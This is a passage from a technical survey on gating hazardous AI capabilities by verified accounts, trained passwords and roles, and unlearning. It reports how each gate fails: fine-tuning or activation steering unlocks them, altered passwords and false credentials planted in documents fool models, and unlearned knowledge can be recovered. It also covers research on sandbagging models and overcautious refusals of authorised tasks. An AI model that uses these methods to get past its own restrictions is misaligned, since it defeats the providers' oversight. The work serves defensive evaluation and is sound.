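Verification can reject eligible applicants, as an earlier version of Anthropic's help page warned would occasionally happen, and it can also approve the wrong people. To make wrongful approval less likely, Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Even perfect checks would show only who a person is, and the five worrying cases that Anthropic published in September involved real scientists. The provider has to rely on monitoring to guard against a qualified person with a harmful aim.

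Approved members still encounter false blocks. Anthropic tells them that the model may still refuse permitted work and that the classifiers may still block it, but its help page gives no rate. *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, a secondary report from Leodex, states that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger the switch to an older model. That figure is not an error rate because it includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones.

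A block does the most harm in an emergency. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Poireault that responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this problem. It can help only teams approved beforehand, because even a two-day review is too slow once an attack has begun.

### Stolen and shared accounts

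When filters are set by account, anyone using an account gets the access granted to its owner. Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. On Anthropic's developer platform, members with Defense Access can currently use only API keys that expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in this tier and require phishing-resistant login.

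These rules do little to stop people from willingly sharing access. OpenAI forbids GPT-Rosalind customers to share credentials, and Anthropic suspends access in every workspace if an organisation exceeds its user limit for the two higher tiers. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, access automatically applies to every user, including those who do no security work, which falls far short of least privilege. An authorised user can also pass on the answers or use them to train another model.

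Companies that resell access make the principal harder to identify. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's partners build its cybersecurity models into their own products and services. SpecterOps (2026) announced in November that it would bring Daybreak Red capabilities to business customers.

### Who gets access

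Wybitul concedes that access controls raise problems of privacy and unequal access. Applicants to Anthropic's programme may have to provide a live selfie along with their ID. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users appealing over flagged accounts may also have to supply a facial template through Persona, an outside company criticised for its data retention.

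The rules also favour established institutions. A small testing firm that lacks an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. An individual cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities.

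Axios argues that such choices give AI companies power over competition in the security industry, because access to models is now an advantage alongside talent and data. In June, Representative Lori Trahan objected that the government was choosing companies one by one, without any law or oversight. Publishing the criteria addresses part of this objection because applicants can see what they need, and Wybitul wanted providers to do so for that reason. But a provider that sets the criteria, judges the evidence and can withdraw access at its sole discretion still has a lot of power.

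Blocking everyone would be more equal, but the defenders who now qualify would lose access. Tiered access can help or hurt the people left out, depending on what verified users do with the model. A small hospital benefits if a vetted researcher finds and fixes a flaw in software it uses, while a small security firm may lose clients to a competitor with a better model.

### What remains in the weights

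Filters set by account do not damage related knowledge in the weights, so their collateral consists of false blocks.

The filters suppress the capability but don't remove it. In OpenAI's tests on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The model the public uses can therefore do advanced offensive work, although it refuses nearly all such requests in OpenAI's other test. Similarly, in biology, GPT-5.5 scored 53.7% on questions about failed virology experiments, slightly above the 51.2% scored by GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI had not specifically trained on virology.

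When a classifier misses a dangerous request, only the model's trained refusals can keep the user from using its full capability. The specialised models are trained to refuse fewer requests, so someone who stole their weights would have less training to undo.

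## Passwords and roles that the model is trained to obey

A developer can train the model itself to answer some requests only when the prompt contains a credential, instead of filtering requests from outside. The credential may be a secret password or a role such as "CEO" or "office clerk". A password works only while outsiders don't know it. Roles aren't secret, so the provider has to control who can write one into the prompt. The role usually goes in the system prompt, which the provider places ahead of the user's message.

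### Imitating a weaker model when the password is missing

Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models in 2024 to test elicitation, not to control access, but their recipe is the simplest version of the idea. It needs a strong model, a weak model and a set of problems. The training set combines two kinds of example:

(*x*, the weak model's answer to *x*) and (password + *x* + password, the strong model's answer to *x*).

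For programming problems, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model that the team had fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak model was Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the strong one. The team then trained the Deepseek model on both kinds of example to produce the locked model. Nothing in this data trains the model to forget how to program, since it must still program well on the examples with the password.

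The team used the same method to lock mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They also tried a separate password for each field, which is closer to what a provider with several capability profiles would need. These locks worked less well than the earlier ones, with higher performance without the password and lower performance with it, especially when the fields were hard to tell apart, such as easier and harder mathematics problems.

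### SudoLM's secret key

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lock designed for access control. Without the key, the model refuses restricted questions instead of answering them badly. The key is a string of ten tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary, and authorised users put it in the system prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys.

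Each training example has a question, a detailed answer and a refusal. The team marks one of the two responses as preferred, depending on the question and on whether the key is present. The loss is

−log σ(β[log(*f*(*y*₁)/*f*₀(*y*₁)) − log(*f*(*y*₂)/*f*₀(*y*₂))]),

where *y*₁ is the preferred response and *y*₂ the other one. *f* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, *f*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets the scale, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training multiplies the probability of the preferred response by *e*¹⁰ and divides that of the other by *e*¹⁰. The bracket is then 20, and the loss falls to −log σ(2), or 0.13.

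The preferred response to a restricted question, such as a medical one, is the detailed answer if the key is present and the refusal if it isn't. For a public question, the helpful answer is preferred with or without the key. The full loss is the sum of a term for restricted questions and a term for public ones.

The medical experiment used about 7,320 patients' questions with doctors' replies, a fifth of which the team kept for testing. A second experiment used TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. The team first taught the models all the facts and then locked those about 20 of the authors. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that were authorised with the share of authorised requests that it answered. Most of the test requests were legitimate, so a high F1 can hide a good many leaks. The published scores imply these rates:

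| Base model | F1, medical | Unauthorised medical questions answered | F1, authors | Unauthorised author questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.75 | 0.75% | 97.84 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 | 0% | 98.97 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.83 | 0.5% | 97.06 | 11% |

Medicine is easy to recognise as a subject, but twenty invented authors are much harder to separate from 180 others in the same style. A real provider may need to make similarly fine distinctions, such as between immunology and advanced virology.

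The side effects were small. The medical lock lowered the Llama 3 model's MMLU score from 65.2% to 63.9%, with or without the key. With the key, the model's medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model trained on the same data without a lock.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and report that the models refused every restricted question. This fits poorly with the author questions that the same models answered without a key. The wrong keys were also unrelated random strings, so the test doesn't cover a key with one token changed. Near misses mattered in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which tested a different lock that let models give dangerous advice about extreme sports only when an instruction contained a secret word. Although training had included wrong passwords from a pool of 24 words, altered spellings still unlocked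 a Qwen model, and almost any variant unlocked a Gemma model. On an OLMo model, the instruction worked without any password. A filter that normalised spelling and blocked the exact password did not solve the problem.

### Role labels for organisations

Inside a company, a manager may see most of what subordinates see, and two departments may share some information. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes two invented companies with 20 roles each. The CEO supervises everyone directly in one company and through department managers in the other. A script writes the user's role before each question, where the user cannot edit it.

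The team turned each question into four training examples, each with a different person asking. The lowest role allowed to ask the question and that role's manager get the answer, while a subordinate and an outsider get a refusal. The team used this data to train adapters for six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models granted 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests on questions adapted from an existing dataset, and 30% to 50% on questions written for the invented companies. Training the same models only to judge whether to grant access lowered these ranges to 20% to 31% and 25% to 34%.

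It is much easier for a model to learn that a topic is forbidden than to learn who may ask about it. On the adapted questions, the models that wrote full answers refused at least 97% of requests from roles that did not exist in the company, but only 66% to 76% when the role was real but lacked permission, and 56% to 67% when the role's name was corrupted. In a separate test, a model trained to judge access refused more than 99% of requests on topics forbidden to everyone.

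Databases allow a stricter test, because a program can work out exactly which requests each role permits. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added four roles to each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions that a model has to translate into the query language SQL. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Spider questions that came with a role and its permissions. On new Spider questions, the fine-tuned model let through about 7% of forbidden requests. On BIRD, which it was not trained on, it let through 19%, and 44% of its refusals were mistaken.

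A two-step system that needed no fine-tuning used a model to write the query, then used a model to check it against the role's permissions. With Mistral-7B, the system let through 13% of forbidden requests on BIRD, and 23% of its refusals were mistaken. Every approach did worse with longer permission policies. The fine-tuned model's F1 for refusals fell from 0.77 with short policies to 0.55 with long ones.

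The correct labels in this benchmark came from an ordinary program that compared each query with the role's permissions. A company with the same problem could run that program and avoid the errors. Trained refusals are more useful when no program can tell which permission a question needs, as with a freely worded question about viruses.

### Reasoning about permission before answering

Klisura and colleagues also found that models refused more accurately when they reasoned in writing first. Without that reasoning, the F1 of their best two-step system on Spider fell from 0.88 to 0.80. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write such reasoning every time. The system prompt lists the user's permissions and those that each tool requires, and any retrieved document has its own label. Before answering, the model writes which permission the request needs, which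 permissions the user has, and whether they match. If a user with a chemistry permission asks about biology, the model writes "biology", then "chemistry", then records a mismatch and refuses.

The training data cover users with the right permission, users with a wrong one and members of the public with none. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, applied to the reasoning *T* and the response *Y* together:

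−log *p*(*Y*, *T* | *X*) = −log *p*(*T* | *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

where *X* is the labelled input. The second term trains the model to make its response follow from the decision it has just written. The internal vectors of a trained Llama model fit this picture. At the end of the prompt, permitted and mismatched requests still overlapped, but they had separated by the end of the reasoning.

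Li and colleagues tested three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With a wrong permission, the models answered at most 0.27% of the WMDP questions, even when the prompts used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a refusal). With no permission, the smallest model answered 6.5% of ordinary requests and up to 9.1% of jailbreaks, while the two larger models stayed below 0.3%.

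The restrictions reduced accuracy for authorised users mainly on MMLU, which had 57 different permissions. Llama scored 62.9% on it, against 69.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Mistral scored 57.0% against 67.3%. On WMDP, which had only three permissions, each model came within about two points of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it.

The same team retrained SudoLM to use permission labels. The retrained models answered 79% to 100% of ordinary WMDP requests that came with the wrong permission. This comparison is unfair to the original SudoLM, which has one secret key and only two levels of access, but it suggests that the method is hard to extend to several permissions. Even when the user had permission, the retrained models scored only 24% to 35% on WMDP, where guessing would give 25%, so many of their unauthorised answers gave away little.

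An attacker could also target the written decision. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into the reasoning of an authorised request, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. An attacker would want to insert a false match instead, and this experiment doesn't measure how often that would work.

### Scrambling the final hidden vectors

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, trains a model to answer a question normally when it comes with the key for its role, and to output a marker meaning "blocked" when it comes without a key. The three roles are general questions, code and mathematics. The server also scrambles the model's hidden state, the vector that the output layer turns into the next word, and unscrambles it only for a valid key.

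The scrambler might turn the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3) by swapping the two numbers and then reversing the sign of the new first number. The output layer would produce the wrong output from this vector. Undoing both steps restores (3, 1) exactly. The real scrambler reorders a much longer vector, flips some signs and applies three reflections. The server derives new settings for each request from a secret and a random number.

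Khan tested models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 20 examples per task. On the larger model, the right key unlocked its role for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked it for 3% to 8%. When a prompt had no key, ordinary software returned the "blocked" marker and the model generated no text. The scrambling slowed both models by about 40%.

The method depends on the provider controlling the server. Scrambling destroys no information, and someone with the weights could run the model without the scrambler. Khan therefore assumes that nobody can bypass it and describes the result as practical access control, not cryptographic secrecy. The key can also select parameters, as in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), where it determines which adapter runs.

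### How little fine-tuning opens a lock

Greenblatt and colleagues could often recover most of the locked performance in programming and mathematics by fine-tuning on a single good solution, without the password. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. On code criticism, a few demonstrations worked about as well as 512, but performance stayed well below the level with the password.

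The likely reason is that the lock adds only a simple learned condition and leaves the underlying ability intact. The model contains both a strong and a weak way of answering, and the password selects one. Fine-tuning only has to change the default, and a long solution is strong evidence about which to use. Suppose each token of a good program favours the strong way by half a bit. A program of 300 tokens then provides 150 bits of evidence. On a four-option question, if the strong way is right 65% of the time and the weak way 25%, a correct answer provides only log₂(0.65/0.25), or about 1.4 bits, so it would take about 110 questions to match the program. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't weigh evidence this neatly, but they show why the two kinds of task could differ so much.

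Fine-tuning on one locked field also often restored performance in others, even when each had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "answer correctly" is a more prominent distinction inside the model than "answer correctly in biology". A provider therefore can't assume that separate passwords for virology and cybersecurity work independently. Examples from a field that the team had never locked were less effective at restoring performance, so a customer who fine-tunes a model on unrelated work is less likely to unlock it by accident.

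Rewarding correct answers also recovered the locked ability without demonstrations, provided that the locked model sometimes got a problem right. A model locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which was very bad at mathematics, produced few correct solutions to reward, and recovery was worse. A model that always refuses when locked may be harder to unlock with rewards for the same reason, though demonstrations could still be used.

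These locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with the lock included, to apply sequences of simple functions. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking similar models that were locked after their initial training, but the amount was still small.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found more direct evidence that such locks are superficial. They used a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer science questions badly on purpose. Then, without changing the weights, they adjusted how far the models' internal vectors extended along one direction at one layer. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery, meaning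 the share of lost accuracy restored, was 96%. For example, if accuracy is 90% unlocked and 5% locked, raising it from 5% to 86.6% recovers 81.6 of the 85 lost percentage points, or 96%. The researchers found the direction by comparing locked and unlocked runs, so an outsider without the password could not simply repeat the procedure.

A lock that altered the vectors at many layers resisted this change. A second method still opened it by replaying the model's internal record of a password, and the exact password made little difference.

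Fine-tuning doesn't always unlock a model so well. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), training an adapter brought one password-locked Mistral model to 39% accuracy on average, with large differences between runs, and another to only 21%. But five worked examples in the prompt brought the same models to 58% and 51%. So a lock that holds up fairly well against one attempt at fine-tuning can still fail against someone who can only query the model.

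### When the provider inserts the credential

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that all credentials in the prompt have a structural weakness, because an opponent can fine-tune the model to behave as if the credential were there. The paper proposes a key that rearranges the weights instead. Its objection to prompt credentials is decisive if the developer releases the model openly or someone steals it. The objection matters less if the provider keeps the weights, checks the user's account and adds the credential on its own server. Customers then never need to see the password, and they cannot remove the restriction by fine-tuning unless the provider also offers fine-tuning as a service.

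But a provider that has already identified the user could also enforce the restriction with a filter outside the model. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't take authorisation into account may mix public and restricted knowledge in one response. The filter would then have to block the whole response, even if public knowledge was enough to answer the question. A model given the user's permissions could provide the public part. This is a good reason to give the model that information, but it only weakly supports relying on the model without a filter. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of unauthorised requests and a filter catches 95% of those answers. If their errors are independent, users would receive answers to 0.5% of unauthorised requests. In practice, both may miss the same disguised questions, so the real figure would probably be higher.

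Users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider therefore still needs to watch for repeated refusals on an account.

A user who can't edit the real credential may write a false one in the message. Almheiri and colleagues added false claims of authority, such as claims to be the CEO, to 100 unauthorised requests. A model without special training resisted 70% of these requests. Training on such claims raised this to 87%, but the test used the same general kinds of claim as the training.

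Models that act as agents also read text by other people, which may contain false credentials. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from the first half of 2026 on pairs of nearly identical office tasks, one authorised and one not. A model passed a pair only if it completed the authorised task and declined the other. The models passed 5.8% of pairs when the prompt contained no information about permissions, and 49% when they were given verified labels for the source of each document and a list of what the user could do. With this information, they declined 86% of unauthorised tasks but completed only about 63% of authorised ones. False credentials inside documents misled them in 25 of 300 further runs. Six of the models never followed one, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission.

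Siu and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should check whether actions are authorised. Blocking every unauthorised action this way would raise the pass rate to only 63%, because the software can't make the model carry out permitted actions. The models sometimes refused requests from authorised users because they involved sensitive material, such as personnel records.

Leaked keys are a problem mainly when users hold them. SudoLM has a single fixed key, so one careless user could expose the restricted knowledge to everyone, and the developer would have to retrain the model to replace the key. If only the server holds the key, the provider can close one customer's account without changing the model. The server must keep the key out of logs and answers, and blocking exact copies of it in users' messages may not be enough if the model also accepts slightly altered versions.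 Role labels have no secret to leak, but changing the roles can also require training. Almheiri and colleagues did not develop a way to add or change roles after fine-tuning, which a company would need whenever it reorganised a department.

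## Unlearning a capability after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a capability from the model's weights, so even a vetted virologist would lose access to it. Passwords and role labels, by contrast, leave the capability in the model for anyone who has the right credential.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed that providers deal with this by keeping two models, an unlearned one for ordinary users and the original for approved users such as security professionals and virology researchers. A provider with more capability profiles would need more versions. Unlearned versions cost less than models trained on filtered data, because each one starts from the same pretrained model and needs only a short extra training run. They may also take less storage. RMU, their unlearning method, changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, so a provider could in principle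 store the rest of the model once and swap those layers.

### Raising the loss on unwanted text

The most direct way to unlearn something is to run ordinary training backwards. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, minimises

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain),

where each term on the right is the usual loss for predicting text. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, and the second term keeps its predictions on the retain set good.

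Loss has no upper limit, so GradDiff can push a model's loss far above what random guessing would give. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it unlearn Korean. GradDiff raised its loss on Korean from 3.5 to as much as 35.1 nats, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. A model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. At 35.1, the right token is about seven billion times less likely than under random guessing. The loss alone doesn't show whether the model is avoiding the right token, which would require some information about it, or putting all its probability on an irrelevant one.

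A gentler relative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses only the rejected response from the kind of preference loss that SudoLM uses:

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(*f*(*y*)/*f*₀(*y*))).

Here *y* is an answer the developer wants the model to forget, *f* is its probability under the model being trained, and *f*₀ is its probability under the starting model. As *y* becomes very unlikely, this loss approaches zero and training stops lowering the probability of *y*.

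### Making the model uncertain

MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, trains the model to spread its probability evenly when it reads text from the forget set. It minimises

*L* = *L*(uniform) + *L*(retain),

where the first term measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution. With *V* possible tokens, one such measure is log *V* − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the prediction. Suppose there are four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is about 1.36 bits and the maximum is 2, so the term equals 0.64. It falls to zero when all four probabilities are 0.25.

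This gives the training a natural stopping point. In the Korean experiment, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean to 12.4, almost exactly the level of random guessing, but raised the loss on English only to 4.99. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction, from 87.5% to 79.5%. Arithmetic operations probably have more in common inside the model than English and Korean do.

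### Redirecting internal vectors with RMU

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains the model's internal vectors instead of its output. The developer chooses a layer and draws one random direction *u*, of length 1, which stays fixed. The loss has two parts:

*L*(forget) = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² over the tokens *t* of the forget set,

*L*(retain) = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of the retain set.

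Here *h* is the vector at the chosen layer in the model being trained, *h*₀ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original, and *c* is a large number. The full loss is *L*(forget) + α*L*(retain). On hazardous text, training pulls the vector towards a long, meaningless one. Li and colleagues found that later layers had trouble processing the resulting vectors. On harmless text, training keeps the vector close to *h*₀.

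Suppose the original vector for a token in a virology paper is (3, 1), *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. The target is (6, 8), and the squared distance to it is 9 + 49 = 58. Moving the vector all the way to the target therefore lowers the loss by 58. If the same change to the weights also shifts a vector for harmless text by 0.1 in each coordinate, the retain term rises by only 0.02. But with an α of 1,000, this adds 20 to the loss, which strongly steers training away from such shifts.

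Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark to measure whether unlearning had removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Its first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors to dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, then removed any that seemed sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

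The team applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity. They left chemistry alone because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. In 2024, the results looked very good:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
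| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions. Three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr each left more hazardous knowledge in place or badly damaged the model's general abilities, and most did both.

### Collateral in neighbouring subjects

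MMLU averages 57 subjects, so a model can lose two of them almost completely and still score well. The fullest breakdown by subject comes from the first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT:

| Part of MMLU | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% |
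| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| All subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Both models fell to nearly chance accuracy on virology, although the questions are ordinary exam questions and a nursing student might well ask something similar. The later version of RMU also greatly reduced accuracy in virology and computer security.

The same thing happened with harmless subjects. When the team used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on those subjects and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence, which the team wanted to keep. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics much less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

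The choice of retain set explains some of this. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, which didn't show the model what separates acceptable from hazardous virology. They had also collected biology papers to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because training on similar text tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. A developer therefore has to choose between protecting neighbouring subjects and removing the target thoroughly.

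*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU's random push for treating every feature of the internal vector alike, including features that harmless knowledge also depends on. It proposes a variant, SRMU, that disturbs only selected features. This should help only where the knowledge being removed and the harmless knowledge use different features.

### Restoring the knowledge with unrelated text

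Li and colleagues tested whether RMU had only hidden the hazardous knowledge. Probes of the model's internal vectors scored barely above chance. An automated search for jailbreak wording got an answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. But fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the model's score on the hazardous questions, so they recommended RMU for models whose weights stay with the provider.

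In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tried much harder to recover the knowledge. They compared the published RMU version of Zephyr with a version they treated with NPO and one they only trained to refuse hazardous questions. To measure knowledge even when a model would refuse to answer, they took the most probable of the four answer letters as its answer. The original model scored 64.4% on hazardous biology.

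| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Changing internal vectors, with the weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised passage before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

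The ten unrelated examples came from general biology and did not contain the hazardous facts, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The fourth row is clearer evidence because it involved no training. RMU had added a disturbance on top of a working computation, and cancelling the disturbance restored the original score. The probes failed because they examined vectors that still contained the disturbance.

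RMU held up worse than ordinary refusal training when the models were fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples. NPO held up better, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it only to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the suppressed capability in all three models.

Łucki and colleagues assumed an opponent who can inspect and change the model and who, for some attempts, also has the model from before unlearning. RMU's designers had not assumed either kind of access. A customer of a hosted service can't reproduce most of the results in the table, but if the provider allows fine-tuning, the customer could accidentally undo RMU by training on harmless data. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider run unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model. The provider would then have to repeat the unlearning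 for every customised model and check each one for collateral damage.

### Recovering facts the attacker never sees

Deeb and Roger asked how much of the forgotten material survives. Their test, in which fine-tuning on some forgotten facts restored at least 88% of accuracy on others, rests on a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let *U*(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone only if

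*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the final weights would have been no different in any predictable way. If someone could read the right year from the weights 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, about 0.53 of the original 1 bit would remain.

Deeb and Roger tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They unlearned from plain text but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that only disrupted one format would not pass. To check whether the unlearning had been too weak, they increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to guessing level. Fine-tuning still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

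Results differed for randomly generated birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning. After GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. After RMU, most of the birthdays were still recoverable. Facts from a short fine-tuning run may be stored more superficially in the weights than facts from pretraining. A method that passes a test on invented authors or birthdays may therefore fail on virology, and many unlearning experiments use invented facts.

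The test might fail if a model hides each fact separately, because unlocking some facts would not unlock the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which guaranteed that the information was still there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test can still miss facts that a model hides in many different places, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they were only hidden.

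### Tampering as a way to test

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on one model, Llama 3 8B. They tried to recover hazardous biology with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the weights or internal vectors. They rated each method before any attack with an unlearning score:

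score = [(fall in hazardous accuracy) − (fall in general ability)] / (original hazardous accuracy − 25%).

RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 70% to 26% and lowered a weighted average of three general tests by 6 points. This gives it a score of (44 − 6)/45, or 0.84, where a perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting (RR), which also disrupts internal vectors, scored highest, at 0.96.

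| Method | Hazardous biology, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

RR appeared to work almost perfectly when tested only with prompts. Fine-tuning undid the leading methods within 16 steps. TAR, which trains a model to resist tampering, held up best, but the model trained with this version of TAR could barely write fluently.

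Che and colleagues argue that testers should tamper with a model even if its users will only send it prompts, because the best known jailbreak gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. In their experiments, the success of fine-tuning tended to rise and fall with that of prompt attacks, and usually exceeded it. Fine-tuning can therefore provide a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered jailbreak might recover. The estimate may be much too cautious for some models, as the gap between 28% and 66% for RR suggests, and a provider who relied on it alone might withhold a model that is safe enough behind an API.

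Some of this fine-tuning used biology papers related to the questions, so part of the gain could be new learning, though probably not much of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered such papers out of pretraining. The resulting models still resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, so sixteen steps are far too few to teach the subject from nothing.

### Copying the unlearned model into fresh weights

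All these failures could have a common cause. Unlearning adjusts weights that already contain the capability, and a small adjustment can change the output without removing the capability. Lee and colleagues tested this with an ideal teacher, a model trained only on English. They trained a bilingual English and Korean model to imitate the teacher in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the teacher learned it. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did.

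Matching the outputs of a model that never had the capability is therefore not enough, because the starting weights also matter. So one method is to suppress the capability with ordinary unlearning, then train a new network to imitate the suppressed model, a process called distillation. The new network is trained only on the suppressed model's outputs, so it learns English but almost no Korean.

In both the language and the arithmetic experiments, distilled models resisted relearning much better than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some relearned about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The attack was fairly strong, with 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean (0.8% of what the original model had seen) and the most successful of ten learning rates counted at every point.

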